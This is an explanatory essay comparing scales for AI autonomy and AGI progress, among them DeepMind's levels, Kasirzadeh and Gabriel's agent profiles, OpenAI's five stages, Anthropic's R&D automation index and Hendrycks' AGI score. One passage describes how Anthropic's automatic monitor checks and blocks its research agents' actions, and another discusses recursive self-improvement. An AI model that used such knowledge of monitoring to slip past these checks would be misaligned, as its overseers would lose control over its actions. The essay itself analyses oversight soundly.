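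The two scales use some of the same words for different things. "Consultant" refers to the AI at DeepMind's level 2, where a person leads, but to the user at level 3 of the scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, where the AI leads. DeepMind also uses "Expert" in two senses. On its performance scale the word means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and on its autonomy scale it means an AI that leads the work.

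A practical advantage of a scale based on the user's role is that a designer can set the level by deciding when the software must stop and ask, without judging whether the agent is as good as an expert. But the scale gives no guidance on which level is safe, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit evidence about an agent's behaviour to an outside body, which would certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover a particular technical specification, including the model and its tools, in a particular environment. A developer who changed the model or gave the agent access to a bank account would presumably need to apply again.

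In the car industry, by contrast, the manufacturer assigns the level. A certificate would also separate the maximum permitted level from the level in use, so a hospital could buy an agent certified for level 4 and run it at level 2. Where several agents interact, a developer could use a certificate to check how far someone else's agent may go without asking its user.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang also suggest testing how little user help an agent needs to reach a set success rate. Suppose the required rate is 80%, and an agent completes 60% of its tasks alone and 85% when a user answers one question per task. It would fail as a level 5 agent but might pass at level 3. Because the result depends on capability, capability again serves as evidence for how much autonomy to allow.

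### Four dimensions in place of one

Grading autonomy by what the user does leaves out how much damage an agent could do. The user is only an observer whether an unsupervised program is playing Go or running a power station. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
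|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal (the person or people in charge) dictates | No goal | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task, with direct oversight of the rest | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
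| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into sub-goals | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many difficult sub-goals | The majority of human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Interprets vague aims and generates its own goals | All human cognitive tasks |

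The fourth dimension, efficacy (E), is an agent's power to change its surroundings. It depends on the size of the agent's impact and on whether its environment is simulated, mediated (where the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. An agent that can only observe scores 0. Any other agent gets 1, 2 or 3 points for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, plus 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for a mediated one or 2 for a physical one.

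By this sum, complete control of a simulation scores 3 (3 + 0), as does a constrained ability to move physical objects (1 + 2). Adding the two parts treats the step from simulated to mediated as equal to the step from constrained to intermediate impact, though both parts are rankings without a unit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rules of thumb and say that some uses may need other weightings.

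They use the four ratings to build "agentic profiles". A Waymo driverless car is rated A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. ChatGPT-3.5, without tools, is rated A.2, E.2, GC.3 and G.3. A single ranking would hide that the car works with far less human direction and can injure people directly, while the chatbot covers more kinds of task.

DeepMind's matrix classifies both a driverless car and a Go program as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how narrow or general it is. They place AlphaGo at G.1 and the Waymo car at G.2 on their scale, which has higher levels than ChatGPT-3.5's for systems that cover most or all cognitive domains.

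This is an improvement, but it has drawbacks. DeepMind ties generality to a stated standard of performance, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write of "mastery" and of operating "successfully" without saying how well a system must perform. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 as having mastered several domains, although DeepMind's researchers rated ChatGPT only Emerging. G.4 requires a "majority" of domains, which is as hard to count as DeepMind's "most" tasks.

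Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also derive safeguards from each dimension. They think periodic review may be enough for an A.1 agent, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Physical agents call for stricter safety measures than simulated ones. Complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent is doing what people want, and a fault in a highly general agent can spread from one sector to another. They consider full autonomy (A.5) undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and robustly aligned with what people want.

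### Anthropic's ratings of its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied an autonomy scale to its own AI research. The scale came from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI had divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Its researchers rated how far AI had automated each task and called their ratings "quite subjective".

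| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1, Marginal | Occasionally looks something up or polishes a report | The work, much as before |
| 2, Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Most of the work, and review of everything |
| 3, Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
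| 4, Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, Autonomous | The task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Anthropic's Automation Levels run from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the resulting measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, as a prototype. Anthropic worked from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work.

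Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of research and development at AL4, the level at which Claude "leads" the work, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, which puts more than 64% at AL3 exactly. None of the measured work was at AL5, which Mint describes as requiring a system to identify a problem, decide what work it needs, build and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

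A share of work is measured in percentage points, while levels have no unit, so it makes sense to say that the AL4 share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. But the share can change quickly without a comparable change in the technology. If, in February, Claude needed slightly too much direction on many tasks to count as leading them, a modest improvement could move all those tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once. The remaining tasks might be much harder to move.

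Like a rating in DeepMind's matrix, the share also depends on how the raters divide the work into tasks. Epoch AI's researchers split a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, a sensible rule that leaves room for judgement. They also warn that future AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks people do now, such as writing memos to colleagues, and might do research in ways that no list of human tasks would include.

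Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself points to the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to judge AI-generated work. Anthropic kept the records and made both the model that did the work and the models that rated it. The 26% figure may be right, but outsiders have little means of checking it. They also can't compare it directly with OpenAI's claim, earlier the same month, to have built an "automated research intern".

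The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster projects get. If AL4 work had once taken 26% of a project's time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, the project would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise the work, or larger, because Claude also helps with the rest and can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

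In November, the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published a review of how fast Anthropic was developing its systems. The company gave METR internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded that the pace had about doubled in a year, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times and that METR thinks research done by AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

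This supports the claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it is not an audit of the 26% figure. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes several measures that would depend less on how someone interprets the word "leads". One is the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labour. An accountant could audit that figure, although it would also rise if chip prices went up.

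### One coding agent in two settings

Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs in an online shop's software. An engineer sends it a short description of a bug, and it finds the cause, writes a fix and runs the shop's automated tests. It does only this kind of work, about as well as the median professional programmer.

In the first setting, an engineer reads and approves every change before it goes live. In the second, a change goes live as soon as it passes the tests. The agent calls an engineer if the tests fail, and otherwise the engineer only looks through a log at the end of the day.

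| Scale | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, performance and generality | Competent, narrow | Same |
| DeepMind, autonomy | 4, Expert | 5, Agent |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | 4, user as approver | 5, user as observer |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.3 | A.4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.3 | E.3 or E.4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, goal complexity | GC.3 | Same |
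| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, generality | G.2 | Same |
| Epoch AI, automation | 4, Leads | 4 or 5 |

When the engineer stops approving changes, the agent's software stays the same, and so do its performance, generality and goal complexity. All the ratings that record human involvement rise, or may rise. DeepMind's researchers expected level 5 autonomy to become likely only with an Exceptional AGI, and this agent is a Competent narrow system. The shop's owner can still remove the approval step, but whether the agent then belongs at level 5 depends on whether it calls the engineer when it should.

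The efficacy rating is uncertain because the three kinds of environment do not quite cover live software. The agent's environment is mediated if a person must approve its work before it reaches customers. Without approval, the agent changes the shop directly but doesn't handle physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave an earlier Claude model, which could operate a computer, E.3, reasoning that it worked mainly through people. Someone who thinks an unsupervised change to a payment page is as serious as a physical act would choose E.4.

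On the automation scale, the agent reaches level 5 if sending a description of the fault counts as "little" human involvement. If level 5 also requires the agent to find the fault itself, as in Mint's description, the agent stays at level 4.

Anthropic's research agents work under a third arrangement, in which software approves their actions. Raj reports that an automatic monitor checks every action they take on the company's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. People could not approve every decision at that volume, since one reviewer spending a second on each would need almost 32 years. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that another AI system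 may exercise control over an agent, so they could count the monitor as a limit on the agents' autonomy, but it would not change the agents' rating on a scale based only on the user's role.

Human approval can also lose its value without any change in the system's rating. If the coding agent produces 200 changes a day, an engineer who spends two minutes on each needs six hours and forty minutes. If she spends ten seconds on each, she finishes in just over half an hour and probably misses most of the mistakes, but she is still the approver on every scale. *Defining AI Agents* also cites 2026 research by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

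## OpenAI's five stages, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI drew up its own scale in 2024, about eight months after DeepMind's researchers posted theirs. The company and the press have called its five steps levels, tiers and stages. Each step corresponds to a kind of activity, from holding a conversation to doing the work of an organisation.

### What OpenAI told its staff and the public

OpenAI's leaders presented the scale at a staff meeting on 9 July 2024. Two days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* described the scale, relying mainly on a company spokesperson. Executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together. They planned to ask employees, investors and the board for comments, and might change the levels in response.

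Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that defined each level in a few words. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed those definitions the following week. The table shows them beside Bloomberg's fuller account.

| Stage | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in 2024 |
| 2, Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
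| 3, Agents | Systems that can take actions | Spends several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4, Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Comes up with new innovations |
| 5, Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

On 23 July OpenAI said in a statement on X, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024), that it was developing levels to "categorize and track AI progress". It said that this was a work in progress and that it would "share more soon", but it did not define the levels in the post. OpenAI researchers also wrote a paper on levels of capability, but the company did not publish it.

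The more demanding requirements therefore come from a news report, and the difference matters most at stages 3 and 4. At stage 3, a thermostat counts as a system that can take actions, but it can't manage someone's affairs for several days. At stage 4, a program that suggests useful molecules can aid in invention even if chemists do most of the inventing.

### Activities without a pass mark

DeepMind's Competent level at least specifies a comparison group (skilled adults) and the share of them a system must match (half). OpenAI's stages have no percentile, set of tasks or required success rate. Bloomberg's description of stage 2 refers to a person with a doctorate but doesn't specify a field, so it is unclear which problems the system has to solve. Axios warned that AI companies "might just be transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another", since "human-level problem solving"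 could be as hard to specify as AGI.

The stages also measure different things. Stage 2 measures performance, stage 3 mostly autonomy, stage 4 the novelty of what a system produces, and stage 5 the amount of work it can coordinate.

AGI does not appear on the scale. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at level 4, level 5, or an unannounced level 6. She suspected that the vagueness suited the company, though she had no direct evidence of its motives.

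A system might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter without reaching stage 5. It could outperform people at most paid jobs, one job at a time, and still be unable to coordinate a large firm. Another system could run a small online shop from end to end but be useless at most other jobs. It might then reach stage 5, because it does the work of an organisation, without being AGI under the Charter.

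Another objection is that the upper stages describe superintelligence, not human-level AI. No single person can do all the work of a hospital, so a system that could would surpass any individual over a very wide range of tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: a humanlike mind that is much faster, a mind of much higher quality, and a collective of lesser minds that together outperform any individual. Stage 5 resembles the collective form. Even a stage 2 system might count as the fast form if it solved in seconds problems that take a person with a doctorate an hour.

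OpenAI could reply that stage 5 only requires a system to match an ordinary organisation. A hospital does things that none of its staff could do alone, and few people would call it superintelligent. A thousand copies of a system no cleverer than a competent employee might do the same work if they could cooperate. This seems a fair answer for stage 5, but it makes the scale less useful for tracking progress towards superintelligence, because a system that matched a hospital and one that far surpassed every hospital would both be at the top stage.

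### Can a system skip a stage?

The definitions allow a system to meet stage 4 before stage 3. Suppose an AI system designs catalysts, and each design has a 1% chance of working. If testing is cheap enough for chemists to try 200 designs, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Now suppose the same system spends several days organising a conference. The job takes 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the whole job. The chance that the system finishes is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Both calculations assume that the designs, or the steps, succeed or fail independently. The system is a fairly dependable innovator but a very unreliable agent, because chemists can discard 199 bad designs, while a single serious mistake ruins the conference.

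Some real systems also skip stages. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, helps researchers look for new drugs, so it fits the short definition of stage 4, but it cannot hold a conversation or book a train ticket. OpenAI could exclude it by limiting the scale to general systems, but the definitions in its document include no such limit. Many taxi firms and grocers also run well without anyone who has a doctorate, so an AI system might do the work of a simple organisation without reaching stage 2.

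One number can sum up what a system can do only if meeting a stage implies meeting all the lower ones, as being taller than 180 centimetres implies being taller than 170. Psychologists call a set of conditions with this property a Guttman scale. Suppose one system meets stages 1 and 4 and another meets stages 1, 2 and 3. The first ranks higher if we go by the highest stage met, but lower if we count stages or require them in sequence. In that case the numbers don't provide an agreed order, and a checklist of the five activities would be more informative.

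### Which stage OpenAI claimed to have reached

At the July 2024 meeting, executives told employees that OpenAI was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. On 18 September, Altman said that OpenAI's new model o1, which works through a problem before answering, was taking the company to the beginning of stage 2. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), he added that the move from level one to level two "took a while" but that level two "enables level three relatively quickly".

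His remark supports the order of those two stages, because an agent has to plan and a system that reasons better should make better plans. The remark doesn't support putting stage 3 before stage 4, since a system can have a good idea without being able to carry out tasks on its own.

On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described it as a research preview. At the end of the launch broadcast, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Altman called Operator "the beginning of our step into Agents Level 3 on our tiers".

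In the broadcast, a presenter asked Operator to book a restaurant table for seven o'clock. It offered 7.45, but after he agreed, it found that the table was gone and looked for another time. It also filled a grocery basket and searched for basketball tickets, and the presenter estimated he had done a week's errands in about 15 minutes. The model behind Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer software, compared with 72.4% for people.

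Operator clearly met the short definition of an agent, but the demonstration fell far short of acting on a user's behalf for several days. Some of the interruptions were deliberate, because OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying anything, so the OSWorld score is stronger evidence that it was still unreliable. But OpenAI had not tied stage 3 to any test, so a score of 38.1% could neither support nor refute Altman's claim. Both times, he spoke of the beginning of a stage, and without a pass mark nobody can tell when a system has completed one.

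### An intern by September 2026, a researcher by March 2028

In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted on a livestream that the company would have systems able to do AI research at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Altman called the 2028 goal a "true automated AI researcher". He said he would rather define that than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He also wrote that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

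OpenAI's 2028 goal has a deadline, so unlike a stage it can be missed, but only if people agree on what counts as meeting it. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the goal to mean a system that handles entire research projects by itself. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, gave a milder version, saying that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working alongside its researchers. If AI did a third of the research but never completed a project alone, OpenAI could reasonably claim to have met the June version but not Harvey's.

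On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is more specific than any of the five stages because it names a field, a rough task length and the human's role. But it includes no required success rate and no limit on human help.

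Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, which is roughly equivalent to each person running one agent around the clock. That figure includes any time agents spent on mistakes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point, that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

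OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help.

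This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since an intern works under direction and may ask for help, but it suggests that the agents were some way short of stage 3 as described to Bloomberg. Those tasks would fit within one working day. OpenAI acknowledges that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they probably needed more help with work that would take a person several days. High-level planning also remained a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI supplied the agents, the records and the AI system that graded them, as Anthropic did for its automation index.

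The announcement gave no stage number and was mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that this seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki published an essay at the same time calling for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that it would slow or stop if it could not make its systems safe enough. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders may struggle to tell whether OpenAI failed to build one or chose to wait.

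### A three-level academic scale

*How Far Are We From AGI*, a survey of AGI research by Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024), proposes a three-level scale that ends with self-improvement. (Its first author, Tao Feng, is not the Feng who proposed grading agents by the user's role.) At level 1, "Embryonic AGI", a system matches or beats people on particular benchmark tasks, and the survey places GPT-4 there. At level 2, "Superhuman AGI", a system can fully replace people in real-world tasks without human intervention. At level 3, "Ultimate AGI", it can take a vague goal and improve itself without people, though Feng, Jin and colleagues concede that this may be impossible.

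Full replacement is a clearer condition than OpenAI's "can take actions", because an observer can check whether a person had to step in. On this scale, OpenAI's research intern would still be at level 1 for research.

The survey also breaks the levels down into 17 criteria, some of which concern alignment with what people want. A level 1 system follows instructions accurately, a level 2 system also follows a given user's preferences, and a level 3 system aligns strongly with the values of society. A system that ran a company well but against its owner's wishes would therefore fail level 2, although it might meet OpenAI's stage 5.

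Having so many criteria makes the levels harder to apply consistently. The survey's text describes level 2 systems as creative and innovative, but its table lists these traits only at level 3. The survey also has no rule for a system that meets only some of a level's criteria, so an inventive system that could not improve itself has no definite place on the scale.

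## From named levels to measured scores, 2025 and 2026

From 2025, several research groups tried to replace a single overall level with a separate grade for each mental ability. They graded different abilities, compared systems with different groups of people, and disagreed about whether the grades should be combined into a single number.

### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 to help governments plan for schools and jobs. Its experts wrote a five-level scale for each of nine human abilities. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes a system that matches people in every aspect of that ability.

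The experts placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They placed them at level 2 for social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. These placements rest largely on expert judgement of published research and benchmarks, rather than on a sample of people who took the same tests as the systems.

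The nine ratings average about 2.4, but an average of ordinal levels means little. The five levels are also coarse, so a system could improve a great deal at language and stay at level 3. The indicators therefore show governments roughly where AI is weak but are a poor guide to how fast it is changing.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed scoring AI systems from 0% to 100% in *A Definition of AGI*. A score of 100% means that a system matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

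The researchers took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. For over a century, psychologists have given people many mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test, for instance, tend to do well on others. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and general intelligence at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already noted that the usual branches of AI research, such as reasoning, learning and perception, roughly correspond to some of the theory's abilities.

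One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built their list from the rest. The table shows two OpenAI models' scores, out of ten, for each ability on the list.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
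| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding to it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
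| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Within each ability, the points go to narrower skills. Commonsense knowledge is worth two points. A system earns both if it scores above 85% on a test of everyday physics and above 80% on a test of everyday moral judgement, and otherwise earns none. Science is also worth two points, based on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. The top mark in physics, chemistry or biology earns one point, and top marks in any two earn both, so a system could get full marks for science without knowing any biology.

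Hendrycks and colleagues use pass marks like these instead of a measured human baseline. The top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of those who sit it, but the paper gives no scores for well-educated adults who took the whole set of tests. Most of them would probably score below 100%. For example, a historian who had forgotten calculus would lose two points, and one more if she could not keep a beat. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list.

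"A Definition of AGI" provides task descriptions and examples, and anyone may grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two careful graders may reach different totals. The paper gives no margin of error for its GPT-4 and GPT-5 totals.

### What the rise from 27% to 57% shows

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Of those points, 10 come from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing, and 13 from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model scored anything for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering the name of someone the user introduced yesterday or the plot of a film from last weekend. These models stop learning when their training ends.

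Hendrycks and colleagues call the ways developers work around gaps in a model's abilities "capability contortions". For example, a developer can make a model reread a long record of its earlier work before every answer. This gets expensive, and it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated detail. The researchers worry that people who mistake the workaround for memory will misjudge how close AGI is.

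OpenAI released the two models about 29 months apart, and a straight line through their total scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But no system can pass 90% without some progress on memory storage, and *Continual Learning*, a blog essay, argues that when an ability stays at zero, there is no trend from which to predict when AGI will arrive.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and the journalist Laura Hiscott are more optimistic. They expect most of the missing abilities to yield to "business-as-usual research and engineering". According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("Artificial general intelligence is coming in 2028"), they think only memory storage requires a breakthrough, and they expect an ordinary one. Both essays identify the same gap but differ over whether anyone can forecast how long it will take to close.

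Khoja uses a threshold of 95% for his own forecasts. Each ability is worth ten points, so a system that reaches 95% can have lost at most five points and must have at least half the points for memory storage. A 90% threshold would have allowed a system with no points for memory storage.

In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI has replaced both with stronger models, so the 57% describes AI in 2025.

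### DeepMind's ten faculties and its new baseline

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought that existing measures, among which they cite Hendrycks's, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They published their framework in March 2026, and it shares several authors, including Morris and Legg, with DeepMind's 2023 levels.

DeepMind's list has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, such as whether it is likely to be wrong. Executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting but unhelpful response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Hendrycks gives speed ten points, but the DeepMind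 researchers don't count it as a faculty because it partly depends on hardware and the network. They would measure it separately.

They propose testing a system on many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the researchers would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

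The 2023 matrix compared Competent, Expert and Exceptional systems with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues instead want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. Suppose 5% of that sample can program. A system could then match the sample's median without being able to program at all, and one that programs as well as the median programmer would outperform 97.5% of the sample. The 2023 matrix would have rated the second system only Competent.

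The two baselines may give similar results for attention or simple reasoning, which nearly everyone has, but they could differ widely for legal, medical and coding knowledge, which the new framework counts as part of memory. If DeepMind announces that a system beats the human median, readers will need to know which group of people that median comes from.

The framework describes three example profiles. A system below the median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The researchers prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's best score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

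Well under half of people are above the median on all ten faculties. If scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (0.5¹⁰). The true share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A system with the second profile would be more evenly capable than a typical person.

The paper illustrates all three with hypothetical profiles and does not profile any real system. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the better tests are public. They said they were working with academics to build private ones. Until somebody runs those tests on both people and machines, the framework is a plan for measuring AI, and nobody can use it to confirm or refute a claim that a particular system is AGI.

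### One number for a jagged system

A jagged AI system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. GPT-5, for example, earned full marks for mathematics but none for retaining information from one day to the next. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, calls current systems "jagged AGI" for this reason.

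The more uneven a system's abilities are, the more its overall score depends on how testers combine the individual scores. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 5% on memory storage. The arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 5) / 10 = 81.5%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is (0.9⁹ × 0.05)^(1/10), or about 67%. The minimum is 5%.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which is equivalent to taking the arithmetic mean. This fits badly with their own comparison of a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. They acknowledge that the total could mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

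Fourati proposed a stricter score in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). It uses a family of averages in which an exponent *p* controls how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones:

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is only 33% for the system above. Fourati plots the average for every value of *p* from −1 to 1, rather than picking one, and takes the mean height of the curve, which is about 63% in this example. Applied to the published ability scores, his measure gives GPT-5 about 24%. GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes the average almost zero wherever *p* is below 0, so half of the curve adds very little to the score.

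The table compares the jagged system with one that scores 70% on every ability.

| Rule | Nine at 90%, one at 5% | All ten at 70% | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81.5% | 70% | *A Definition of AGI* |
| Geometric mean | 67% | 70% | Chojecki's index, with weights |
| Mean over exponents from −1 to 1 | 63% | 70% | *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* |
| Minimum | 5% | 70% | DeepMind's conditions on "all ten" faculties |

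The jagged system is ahead under the first rule and behind under the other three. DeepMind's researchers do not calculate a minimum, but their condition has the same effect, because a system is above the median on all ten faculties only if its worst faculty is.

The rules also reward different research. Raising the weak ability from 5% to 15% adds one point to the arithmetic mean and almost eight to the geometric mean. Raising a strong ability from 90% to 100% also adds one point to the arithmetic mean, but less than one to the geometric mean. A company that wanted to advertise a higher arithmetic mean could therefore neglect memory as long as another ability was easier to improve.

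The stricter rules have two serious faults. First, they put a lot of weight on small differences at the bottom of the scale, where a few lucky answers can matter. In the example, a drop from 5% to 1% on the weak ability lowers the geometric mean from 67% to 57%, and a drop to zero lowers it to zero. By that rule GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, which hides 30 points of progress. Second, multiplying scores assumes that 10% represents twice as much ability as 5%, which a list of pass marks cannot establish.

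The geometric mean and the minimum also treat every ability as indispensable, which not every ability is. A deaf scholar who earned no points for auditory processing and full marks for everything else would score 90% by the arithmetic mean but zero by the other two, though nobody would doubt that she was generally intelligent. If she could not form new memories, however, she would need constant help. Burnell and colleagues similarly allow that machines may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The meaning of a zero depends on the ability, and none of these formulas accounts for this unless somebody first decides which abilities are essential.

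### Level gates on a Kardashev-style scale

A designer can make that decision explicit by setting a separate minimum for each ability. Chojecki (2025) calls these minimums "level gates" in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The title refers to the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. Chojecki's scale runs from AAI-0, software that follows a fixed script, to AAI-4, full AGI, and AAI-5, superintelligence.

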